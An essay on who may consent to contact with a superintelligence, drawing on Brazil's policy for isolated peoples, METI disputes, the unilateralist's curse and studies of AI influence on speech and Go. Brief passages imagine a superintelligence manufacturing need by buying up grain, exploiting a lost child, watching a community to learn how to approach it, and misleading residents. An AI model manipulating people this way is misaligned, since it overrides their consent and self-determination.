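On the evening of 12 February 2025, a young man in a loincloth walked into Bela Rosa, a village on the Purus River in the Brazilian Amazon, carrying two logs. Maisonnave reported for the Associated Press that villagers thought he was asking for fire, and that one of them tried without success to show him how to use a lighter. Officials from Funai, Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, took him to a nearby facility, and the next afternoon he went back into the forest. Funai sent a health team to check whether he had been exposed to disease and set up surveillance to keep visitors away from his group.

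A few days later, officials realised that he was still in the area, now with a woman and a baby about a year old. Funai had confirmed in 2021 that an isolated group lived in this area, Mamoriá Grande. Daniel Cangussu, the official in charge, told Mongabay that the group usually moves to the headwaters before the rains. This family had somehow stayed behind in flooded lowlands with little to eat. Funai staff went into the forest to support them, and the family chose to camp close by. They had no common language, but they shared food and hunted together. Health workers ran tests and handed out vitamins because the family looked thin and anaemic.

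Brazil had prepared for such an event. For decades the state had sent expeditions to contact isolated peoples, but it stopped in 1987 because disease and violence had killed so many of them. Funai now locates isolated groups without meeting them and tries to protect the areas where they live. It also stays ready for groups that come looking for contact. That readiness matters as much as the rest of the policy, since a ban on contact alone would have left the family hungry.

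Keeping outsiders away burdens other people. In December 2024 Funai restricted entry to nearly 260,000 hectares around the group. A fifth of the proposed Indigenous territory overlaps with a reserve where about 1,500 riverside families live off the forest. A former president of their association complained that people could no longer enter to tap rubber, gather nuts, fish or hunt. Two senators filed a bill to suspend the order, and in March 2025 Funai met residents of Bela Rosa to look for a compromise.

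The family was still near the officials that month. Cangussu said that the next step depended on them. If they rejoined their relatives when the river fell, Funai would go on protecting the territory, and if the relatives came down to join them, Funai would have a larger group to protect. The Centro de Trabalho Indigenista, a Brazilian organisation that works with Indigenous peoples, describes a 2026 documentary about Funai's work at Mamoriá Grande, in which an expedition studies traces left in the forest by isolated people but does not meet them. It also reports that UN experts spent ten days in Brazil in June 2026 and promised recommendations on protecting isolated peoples.

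### Whether one family can speak for its people

The choices of two adults cut off from their group are a poor substitute for a decision by that group. The man seems to have come out because he needed fire, which does not show that he wanted doctors, schools or a permanent relationship with Brazil. Even if he did, he may have had no authority to ask for them on anyone else's behalf. Officials do not know how his people make decisions, and they could not ask him because nobody could translate.

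On the other hand, someone always has to make contact first. If officials required proof that a whole people agreed, no people could ever begin contact, and the exception in the no-contact principle would be useless. The UN guidelines refer to a people's need for contact as well as its wish, and the hungriest members will often be the first to show that need. Repeated visits by different people who asked for more than emergency help would be better evidence of a collective choice.

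It is sensible to read the family's approach as permission for contact with them, to give the help they appeared to want. Funai acted more or less on that basis. The others are still at risk, because the three could take an infection home or change what the group wants by telling their relatives about plentiful food. Health checks reduce the first risk, but nobody can do much about the second. Still, refusing help for that reason would have meant letting a baby go hungry to keep other people's isolation perfect, which is hard to defend.

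Like the man with the logs, the nurse has an urgent need and no mandate. If she walked to the border, a superintelligence that followed Funai's example could answer her questions about her patients without treating her visit as an invitation to address the settlement. But her case is weaker than his, because she can ask her neighbours before she goes, and the settlement has institutions that could give her a mandate or refuse one. The superintelligence could therefore reasonably ask her for a mandate, although Funai could not reasonably have asked the man for one.

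### Walker and Hill's case for planned contact

Some anthropologists think that outsiders should initiate contact. In *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, Walker and Hill (2015) proposed "controlled contact" with the isolated peoples of South America. Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarises their reasoning. Loggers, miners and drug smugglers are entering the forests, and some groups that recently emerged had fled from them. Isolation therefore cannot last, they argue, and leaving these peoples alone exposes them to a worse kind of contact. Governments should instead plan the contact and provide enough food, along with medical staff and cultural translators prepared to stay for at least a year.

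Hill, who has worked with recently contacted peoples for decades, adds that many of them say they stayed isolated because they feared outsiders would enslave or kill them. He says that after peaceful contact they tend to value the medical care and the company. According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, the two anthropologists also doubted, on genetic and immunological grounds, that isolated populations could survive long term.

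*Crash and Rebound of Indigenous Populations in Lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) examined how 238 Indigenous populations in Brazil fared after contact. All suffered heavy mortality during and soon after contact, but most were growing again within a decade. The study left out peoples that had died out after contact, which would have lowered the average. But many of the contacts it covered involved little medical care, so the results may be a weaker guide to what a well-equipped team could achieve.

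Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* replies that many of the people involved died as a result of the contacts the editorial offered as examples. The organisation, which campaigns for tribal peoples, says that more than a hundred uncontacted groups exist and that they thrive where their land is protected. It quotes Olímpio Guajajara, a member of a contacted people in Brazil, who called controlled contact "another genocide". It also says that someone used Hill's remark that no group wants to be isolated for ever to justify the actions of John Allen Chau, a missionary killed in 2018 by the Sentinelese of the Andaman Islands after he landed among them.

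Feather (2015), in *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, doubted that any government would run contact as carefully as the plan required, because oil companies and loggers would gain from contact and try to take it over. In Peru, he wrote, the state had already opened roughly a third of a reserve for isolated people to gas extraction. He agreed with Walker and Hill that these peoples' chances are slim unless protection improves greatly, but he took this as a reason for governments to enforce the protection. John Bodley, an anthropologist whose letter appeared beside Feather's, noted that AIDESEP, the main Indigenous organisation of the Peruvian Amazon, supports the existing policy. He thought contact might simply add isolated people to the world's poor.

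Whether contact is inevitable depends partly on the governments that would use that claim to justify making contact, which weakens the claim. A state that lets loggers into a reserve cannot fairly cite them as the reason to send in its own team. But if armed smugglers are two days' walk from a particular camp, waiting may be the worse choice, and the Ecuadorian judgment allows for emergencies.

Hill's point about fear is more troubling. If people stay away because they expect outsiders to kill them, and these outsiders would not, the refusal rests on a mistake that nobody can correct without contact. But the expectation is often reasonable. Zé Bajaga Apurinã, an Indigenous leader from the Purus, told Mongabay that the region once had more than a thousand groups and now has about ten. Hill's reports of people who were glad of contact also come only from those who survived it.

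### What the settlement could borrow

How far the principle extends beyond the Amazon depends on what justifies it. Macrì (2025), in *Reflecting on the Right to Self-Determination as the Primary Ground for Protection*, describes two possible grounds, self-determination and the right to life. A UN forum on Indigenous issues treats self-determination as the main ground, but Macrì argues that the right to life is easier to enforce, since states may not suspend it in an emergency and are less inclined to see it as a threat to their sovereignty. In the Amazon, both grounds support the same rule. If doctors could make contact medically safe, however, the right to life would give little reason to stay away, while self-determination would give as much reason as before.

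The settlement is already in something like that position. A conversation with a superintelligence can't give anyone measles. It may expose the residents to arguments they are badly prepared for, but they can doubt an argument, which gives them a defense they don't have against a virus. Dangerous methods aren't a reason to forbid every greeting either, because the settlement could inspect what the nurse brings home. Without the danger of disease, the principle is much less urgent here than in Brazil and Ecuador.

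The residents also know roughly what they are refusing. They have heard of the superintelligence, share a language with it, and can vote on a reply and post it at the border. Outsiders don't have to infer their wishes from empty camps and thrown spears, as they do with isolated tribes. Another human community could ask them whether they want contact. Asking would itself be contact only if the superintelligence did it, and its message might then influence the answer. The settlement can avoid this by deciding for itself when to reconsider.

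The superintelligence's duty to wait is worth keeping because it gives the residents time to argue among themselves before anyone makes them an offer. The court's version of precaution also applies, because people cannot unlearn what contact teaches them. But so does Sierra Porto's objection that caution can do harm, since the nurse's patients may die while the settlement is being careful. Distant monitoring applies poorly to a superintelligence. Funai studies old campsites to keep outsiders away, whereas a superintelligence that watched the settlement for years might learn exactly how to approach it.

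The principle's greatest weakness is that the stronger party usually decides whether the community has begun contact. Funai had little to gain from treating a man with two logs as speaking for his people. But a superintelligence that wanted contact could treat a lost child as an invitation, or buy up the grain the settlement depends on and then respond generously when hungry residents came to the border. An approach should not count if the party approached created the need for it. The settlement could write that into its rules, along with the exact form an invitation must take.

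The no-contact principle determines which side may begin contact, but it would also have to specify whether a single resident, a majority or a council may do so on the settlement's behalf.

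## Messages to extraterrestrials and the problem of the single sender

Astronomers have argued since 1974 about whether one person may open contact for everybody. That November, a small team under Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send 1,679 binary digits toward a distant star cluster. The message included a crude map of the Solar System and a human stick figure, according to American Scientist's *Who Should Speak for the Earth?* (2021). Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, asked the International Astronomical Union to denounce such messages, and Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* dates the dispute from his protest. The dispute is probably the longest-running one about who may contact a possibly superior intelligence on everyone's behalf. Humans have had radio technology for only about a century, so anyone who answers has almost certainly had it for much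 longer.

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) involves only listening. Sending messages is called METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or active SETI, and it takes very few people. *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (Centauri Dreams, 2016) reports that two people created one message and about 20 helped to transmit it. *Whispering At The Stars* (Benford, 2017) describes a transmission that METI International organised with a Catalan space institute. It sent prime numbers and 36 pieces of music to Luyten's Star, which is 12.4 light years away and has a potentially habitable planet. The earliest possible reply would arrive in about 2042.

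### The case against sending alone

According to Gertz (2016), in *Reviewing METI*, the dispute escalated when Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute in California proposed that the institute start transmitting to the nearest stars. Its board, on which Gertz sat, rejected the proposal, and Vakoch founded METI International to send the transmissions instead. In February 2015, scientists and others, including Elon Musk, published a statement of protest. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* quotes its demand for "a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sends a message.

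One of the signatories gave the simplest reason in HuffPost: "Nobody elected us." The signatory argued that access to a powerful telescope gives a scientist no right to speak for the people of Earth, so the United Nations General Assembly should set the rules. The signatory thought scientists could reasonably debate every other objection to sending messages, but not this one.

Gertz calls messaging extraterrestrials "unauthorized diplomacy" and argues that it is undemocratic because the rest of humanity can neither refuse the message nor change it. Senders who appeal to free speech are relying on one country's constitution to settle a matter that affects every country. Nobody can recall a radio signal, and the people who live with the reply may not have been born when the signal was sent. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) adds that senders cannot take responsibility for a message whose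 effects may come hundreds or thousands of years later.

The science fiction writer and physicist David Brin mainly wants public discussion before anyone transmits. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he proposes open meetings where astronomers would hear from biologists, ethicists and historians of first contact between human societies. His model is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists who had paused some experiments agreed on safety rules and then resumed work. He denies wanting a permanent ban and thinks one would be impossible, because he expects private owners to have powerful enough transmitters within a decade or two.

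These critics want different things. The meetings Brin proposes would inform the sender but leave the decision with him, so he could lose every argument and still send the message. Rules from the General Assembly would take the decision away from him. The dispute over whether FPIC includes a veto is about the same difference between discussing a decision and controlling it.

### Whether it is too late to hide

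In *Are transmissions to space dangerous?*, Shostak (2012) answers that silence would not protect anyone. Aliens who could harm us across interstellar distances would have technology far beyond ours, and could therefore pick up the television, radio and radar signals that have leaked from Earth for decades. He also thinks a ban would burden our descendants, and in a later article asks whether they would have to stop using radar to track dangerous comets, or limit transmissions to colonies elsewhere in the Solar System.

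How far away someone could detect Earth depends heavily on the signal. In *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013) calculated that a receiver of one square kilometre could detect a television station's carrier wave from about 50 light years away, and Arecibo's narrowband radar from about 200,000. The same receiver could have detected transmissions from the messaging project Lone Signal from only 1.5 light years, short of the nearest star. *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025) also finds that planetary radar is detectable from farthest away, with a range about a thousand times that of the best non-radio sign of human technology.

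Shostak is right that Earth has already sent out signals far stronger than most deliberate messages. But radar beams are narrow and brief. Gertz points out that astronomers aim them at asteroids, which seldom have a star directly behind them, and could switch the beams off when one does. Whether anybody has noticed us may depend as much on luck as on how advanced they are.

Brin's better reply, which doesn't depend on any measurement, is to ask why supporters are so eager to send a message if the aliens already know about us and it would change nothing. One answer, which Vakoch suggests in Cato Unbound's *The Importance of Active SETI* (2014), is that aliens may know about Earth but have a rule against disturbing it until humans deliberately say hello. He also argues that an older civilisation would be better at decoding our message than we would be at decoding theirs. In *Active SETI* (2015),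 he raises the possibility that everybody is listening and nobody is transmitting.

This is a reasonable case for sending, but it undermines the claim that sending makes no difference. If a deliberate greeting could change how aliens treat Earth, earlier leakage doesn't excuse the sender from asking other people. The same goes for the nurse. The superintelligence next door already knows the settlement exists, so her link would not give away its location, but she wants the link because of what it would change.

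Vakoch accepts that would-be senders have a duty to promote international discussion, but he doubts that they should have to wait for official approval, since the United Nations is unlikely to debate the matter before anyone finds aliens. He told Nautilus that due process would be "almost impossible to enforce".

*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) distinguishes policies that assume contact will be harmful from those that assume it will be beneficial. As a compromise, it proposes "preliminary neutrality", under which humanity would both listen and send until either succeeds. Although this policy is neutral about what aliens are like, it is not neutral about consent, because it lets some people send messages in the meantime even if others object.

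### The 2026 declaration on replies

On 1 June 2026 the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), an independent association of space experts, updated its rules for researchers who detect a signal. Under the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (IAA, 2026), researchers should report a confirmed detection to the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, then cooperate with international consultations about whether to reply and what to say. The consultations should go through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and "no reply should be sent" until they finish. In its press release, the IAA (2026) describes replying as a decision that belongs to all of humanity, a principle it traces to its first declaration in 1989.

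That is close to the democratic answer on a planetary scale, but the declaration is voluntary. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the drafters wanted it to express the research community's shared view of good practice and chose not to have institutions sign it. The declaration also leaves the procedure for consultations to a later agreement. Nobody yet knows who would vote, or whether a deadlock would mean permanent silence.

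A footnote to the declaration excludes messages sent before any confirmed detection, so its request that astronomers not reply to a signal does not cover messages to stars from which no signal has been detected. The transmission to Luyten's Star would fall outside the declaration. *The Search for Technosignatures* confirms that no policy currently guides or limits such messages.

Vakoch and Brin disagree about how this gap arose. Vakoch says the academy's SETI committee voted three times on calling for consultation before first messages, and that the proposal never won a majority. In Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (2014), Brin replies that an earlier draft protocol contained such a clause for more than ten years, until supporters of messaging packed the meetings that removed it.

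The academy's consultation was small for a decision that belongs to all of humanity. According to its press release, more than 350 researchers took part in the update. Garrett and colleagues write that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses to the main form. The clause on replies was among the most contested. An October 2024 draft made it stricter, the August draft offered a milder alternative, and the September version included the instruction to send nothing while consultations continue.

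Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, argues that neither individuals nor single countries should make such decisions. He wants stronger global institutions to make them, because he considers the United Nations too weak, given its record on climate change and war. He admits that nobody will build these institutions solely to prepare for contact with aliens, though other dangers may require them. The settlement has an easier task because it already makes laws for everyone who lives there. However, it should not copy the footnote, since the nurse wants to send the first message.

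### How the unilateralist's curse works

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a lone sender can be dangerous even if every possible sender is thoughtful and wants what is best for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but one person's misjudgment was enough, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of land.

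In their model, N people can each take some action that affects everyone. Its true value to the common good is V, which nobody knows. Each person makes an estimate that equals V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, V is negative, so a person acts wrongly only when the error is larger than −V. Writing F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance of this is:

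p = 1 − F(−V)

Nothing happens only if all N people hold back. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one person acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that the true value of contact is −1, and that people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly opens contact if her error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so someone opens contact about 58% of the time. With ten people, someone does about 82% of the time.

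The people in the larger group are no more reckless than those in the smaller one. The average estimate is still about −1, and in a big group it would be very close to the truth. But the person with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of ten estimates is usually further above the truth than the highest of five.

Even very cautious people can produce this result if there are enough of them. If each of the settlement's 1,000 adults has a 0.1% chance of opening a channel, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To bring that below 5%, each adult's chance would have to be no more than about one in 20,000. A policy that lets any adult open a private link therefore leaves the decision about first contact to whoever is most enthusiastic.

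These figures assume that people's errors are independent, but neighbours' errors seldom are. Residents who hear the same rumours will make some of the same mistakes. If everyone always made the same error, the thousand would behave like one person and act wrongly 16% of the time. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make a vote less useful, because the majority may be wrong together. A superintelligence that could send messages into the settlement might exploit either situation, by misleading everyone at once or by looking for the one resident most likely to agree.

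The model also assumes that contact has the same value for everyone and that people disagree only because some have misjudged it. But the nurse and her neighbours may agree on the facts while she puts her patients first and they put the school first. She might then not be making a mistake by opening a link, and her neighbours would need to argue about their rights rather than her judgement. The curse would also be milder, though still present, if the settlement could shut off the link without lasting harm.

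### Three ways to lift it

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts, as Brin wants. This may end the disagreement, but people often still disagree after hearing the same evidence. Sharing the information can also be the dangerous act itself, as it would be if the information were a method for making a pathogen.

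People who can't confer can each set a higher threshold for acting. The nurse would reason that if she were the only one of a thousand residents who thought a link was a good idea, she had probably overestimated its value. Sensible bidders reason like this at auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever has most overvalued the item. In one version of the model, the best policy for two people is to act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and for four people the threshold rises to 1. If contact is truly worth −1, a threshold of 1 would cut the chance that any of the four wrongly acts from about 50% to about 9%. To set the threshold, people need to know how many others could act and how much their estimates vary, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the calculation.

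The remaining method is deference, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The nurse may still believe her neighbours are wrong, but she lets the group decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work in the model, because tall people are no more optimistic than short ones. More realistically, people could obey existing laws or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, they could hold back unless they believe one would pass. In the example with five people and a true value of −1, a majority would wrongly approve contact only about 3% of the time. Whether a simple majority is enough for a decision like this is a separate question.

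Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. The people able to act are usually easy to identify, but limiting the vote to them would favour action. A poll of radio telescope owners, for example, could leave out people who never built a transmitter because they thought it was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting everyone affected vote, and excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

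### When deference blocks a good act

The same arithmetic counts against vetoes. If contact is truly worth +1 and any of five people can stop it, at least one will wrongly do so about 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead. Under the veto rule, any one of the settlement's 1,000 adults could block contact in the same way. The 2015 statement requires a "worldwide consensus" before anyone sends a message, and if that means everybody must agree, any person on Earth could block one. According to The Space Review, it is doubtful that the world could reach a consensus on any issue.

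A majority can also block something good. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They write that it isn't clear the world would be better off if everyone had always followed the principle of conformity. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this its main argument.

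"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives several replies to the objection that mavericks have often done good. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage. A wider electorate might have approved of Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, since many outsiders would have wanted to see them. And in societies that punished independent thinking, the curse may have been a useful counterweight. The paper suggests that scientists are now under much less pressure to conform, so the curse may be a greater danger in science than it used to be.

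That last reply is plausible, but it requires somebody to judge which bias is stronger in a particular place. A small settlement where everyone knows everyone may already discourage people from asking for a link, and more deference could then keep it closed for no good reason. The possible damage matters too, because a community can tolerate mavericks trying things that it can later undo, but not things that could kill many of its members.

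The nurse has a weaker case than Ellsberg for acting alone, because she can ask her neighbours first. He could not have asked the public for permission to publish the papers without revealing what was in them. Her position would be closer to his if the superintelligence had offered the settlement's council a cure and the council had kept the offer secret. She would then have a good reason to tell her neighbours about the offer without the council's permission, though not to accept it on their behalf.

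## How far one person's contact spreads to others

The more people who can open a channel, the more likely it is that someone will, but this matters to everyone else only if the effects reach them. If the effects of the nurse's link stay with her and the patients who agreed to it, her neighbours have nothing to consent to and individual opt-in is enough. If the effects usually reach most of the settlement, her consent covers only a small part of them. How far the effects spread is the main factual disagreement between supporters of individual and collective consent, and evidence could settle at least some of it.

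### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists use the letter R for the average number of people to whom each infected person passes a disease. R can also describe the spread of an idea, a habit or a technique. Suppose the nurse learns a new way of treating fevers through her link. On average R other people take it up from her, and each of them passes it to R more. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected total, counting the nurse, is:

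1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 people at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99, rising steeply as R approaches 1. If fifty people each open a link at R = 0.9, together they could affect up to 500 people, half the adults in the settlement, even though the effect of each link soon dies out.

If R is above 1, the rounds grow until the settlement starts to run out of new people. The effect may still die out early, if the first few people happen not to pass it on. Otherwise it reaches a share z of the population, where

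z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

A resident escapes the effect only if no affected person passes it to her. If a share z of the residents are affected and each passes it to R people chosen at random, then on average Rz of them will pick her, and the chance that none does is exp(−Rz). That chance must equal 1 − z, the share of residents who escape. At R = 1.5, z is about 58%, or 580 of the settlement's adults, and at R = 2 it is about 80%, or 800 adults. In the simplest version of the model, z is also the chance that a single opener starts a large outbreak.

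A rule can be useful without stopping every transmission, because so much changes around R = 1. If R is 1.5 and the settlement prevents 40% of transmissions, R falls to 0.9, and one link affects about ten people on average, when it would otherwise probably have affected hundreds. A separate quarter, or a delay before anyone may copy a new technique, might achieve that reduction without forbidding contact.

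The model assumes that people mix at random in a large population, and a settlement of 1,000 adults fits neither assumption well. The nurse mostly talks to colleagues, patients and people on her street, who also talk to one another, so she would often tell people what they had already heard. This slows the spread, but she also meets far more people than a farmer does, which speeds it up.

R measures how many people an effect spreads to, whether it helps or harms them, so a high R is good if a cure is spreading. Some effects reach many people without passing from person to person. If a school closes for lack of pupils, for example, every remaining family loses it on the same day.

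### Chatbot words in human speech

Measuring R for today's AI would require tracing who picked up what from whom, which researchers have barely begun to do. But they have found changes in how people talk. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes. The study now covers episodes up to April 2026. They looked for words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They compared each one with a set of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, weighted to match how often people had said the word before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

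In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, while use fell slightly in sports podcasts. By the last six months of data, use had dropped to 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts, and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

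A podcast guest who says "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT, from a colleague who uses ChatGPT, or from an article written with it. Only the last two would be spillovers, and the recordings don't show which happened. Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This shows that a short conversation can change how people talk without their realising it, but every participant had been in direct contact with the chatbot. The only demonstration that words reach people who never used the chatbot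 is a computer simulation, in which one heavily connected source influenced individuals who had no link to it.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more cautious about speech. It found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted English, but notes that many of them were already becoming more common and that nobody can observe what would have happened without chatbots. Studies that follow speakers over time and record both how much they use AI and how much AI-written language they meet elsewhere would provide better evidence and could begin to estimate R.

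People who don't use AI still encounter its vocabulary. According to *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), words that a chatbot overuses have become more frequent in news writing, while matched ordinary words have not. Journalists may have drafted some of those articles with AI, so the rise is weak evidence that they have absorbed the words themselves, but their readers see the words either way.

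A change in someone's manner could matter more to the neighbours than a change in vocabulary. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had talked with a consistently agreeable chatbot later used more expressions of agreement with other people. A chatbot that opposed them did not make them more disagreeable. Their later conversation partners were affected by someone else's contact, much as the nurse's neighbours would be.

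Changes of opinion may fade before they spread far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the effects of persuasion decayed substantially within months, for both AI and human persuaders. An effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. Someone who loses interest in an idea stops passing it on, which lowers R. But the study tested conversations between strangers, whereas the nurse would repeat the superintelligence's arguments to people who trust her. She could also go back to the link every evening, and the paper does not establish whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

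### Discoveries that outlast the machine

The best evidence that something from a machine can spread through people who never encountered that machine comes from Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. They paid 1,155 people to play a puzzle in which each player makes ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on every move. The best strategy is to accept several losses of 50 points early, because they lead to a part of the network where each move earns 400. People dislike losses, so they seldom find this strategy. A small AI program found it after about five minutes of training.

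The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human. Each new player saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched that player's solutions, and recorded solutions for the next generation. Players knew that some of the players they could copy might be machines, but not which ones.

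In the generation after the machines, 90% of players chose to copy a machine. The machines' strategy of accepting losses first lasted to the final generation in 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines. Of the 15 all-human populations, 14 never found it. In each later generation of the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% of the human players could explain in writing that it pays to accept losses first, so many of them understood what they were copying.

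Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts among people if it is hard for humans to find, easy for them to pass on and visibly better than what they did before. In pilot versions of their experiment, players found the simple strategies without help but could not learn the ones that required long, exact sequences of moves.

The nurse's new fever treatment could easily meet all three conditions. If patients recover in two days instead of five, other people will copy her whether or not they approve of the link. But copying was unusually safe in the game, because a strategy's score reflected everything that mattered about it. In the settlement, a farmer can see that his neighbour's new fertilizer doubles the harvest long before anyone can see what it does to the river. People would copy the neighbour for the harvest and spread any hidden harm too. The experiment also lasted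 about 14 minutes per player and paid people to do well, so it doesn't show how long a discovery would last over years among residents with other things to do.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have learnt from superhuman machines for a decade. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game, and other programs of that strength soon followed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one of these programs to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose markedly. Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game.

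The players did more than memorise the program's answers. About 60% of their moves differed from the program's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, even though nearly every game has by then reached a sequence that no earlier game contained.

A longer record makes it harder to say how much Go programs changed human play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio et al., 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern professionals keep more of these connected fights open at once, as strong programs do. The measure had already started rising after 2008, when programs were improving but could not yet beat the best humans. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since.

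Openings changed even less. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, describes the effect of superhuman AI on them as modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded games. It dates the peak in their variety to the early 1980s and connects the later decline to a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* likewise finds that players had already abandoned some kinds of opening during the internet era. Play could still have improved, since professionals could return to familiar openings and judge the middle of the game better than before. But these findings show how easily someone could blame a new link for a change already under way.

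Most professional Go players now train with AI programs, so the evidence from Go is mainly about people who use them. A player who refused to train with one would still face opponents who had, and would probably lose more often. Competition thus spreads the effects of contact to people who refuse it, and in a profession this small, a very small number of players using the programs is enough to affect the rest.

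### A trap made of individual choices

If people get links because of competition or fear of being left out, the number of links is a poor guide to whether people want them. Social media shows how large the difference can be. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments run in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked active users of TikTok and Instagram three questions about giving up the platform for four weeks. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out their choices.

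| What happens | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the respondent leaves | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The respondent leaves, and other participating students have been offered money to leave too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave, including the respondent | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid to quit alone but would have paid for everyone to quit together. Among TikTok users, 60% were willing to pay for a collective exit from their platform, as were 46% of Instagram users. The most common reason people gave for still using the platforms was fear of missing out.

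These answers are consistent. If a student's position is zero when nobody at the university uses TikTok, then using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 (last row). Leaving alone is $55 worse (first row), so being the only one without it is worth −$79. A student who has to choose between those two will rationally stay on TikTok, and counting accounts would wrongly suggest that the student is satisfied.

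Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about navigation and map apps to test whether students just dislike technology companies or other people's staring at phones. The collective valuation was again lower than the individual one, but it stayed large and positive, so students did not want a world without these apps. The sample is a weaker point of the study, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of the platforms. On the other hand, respondents guessed that the collective exit had only about a 45% chance of going ahead, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

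Suppose every adult in the settlement has a link after five years. All 1,000 might be glad that contact came, or most might wish nobody had a link but feel that being the only farmer or parent without one would put them at too great a disadvantage. A person who wants a link because the others have them may not agree to everyone having one. The settlement has to ask about that separately, preferably before the first link opens, when people can still compare contact with a life they know.

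The experiment gives only limited support to the collective side. It shows that individual choices can fail to express what people want for their community, but 40% of TikTok users were not willing to pay for everyone to leave, and a ban would have taken away something some of them valued. Uses of a link also differ in how they affect others. Advice on a rare illness is probably like a map, since it helps the patient without leaving other people worse off. Advice on how to outbid the farm next door is closer to TikTok because it can leave the neighbor worse off.

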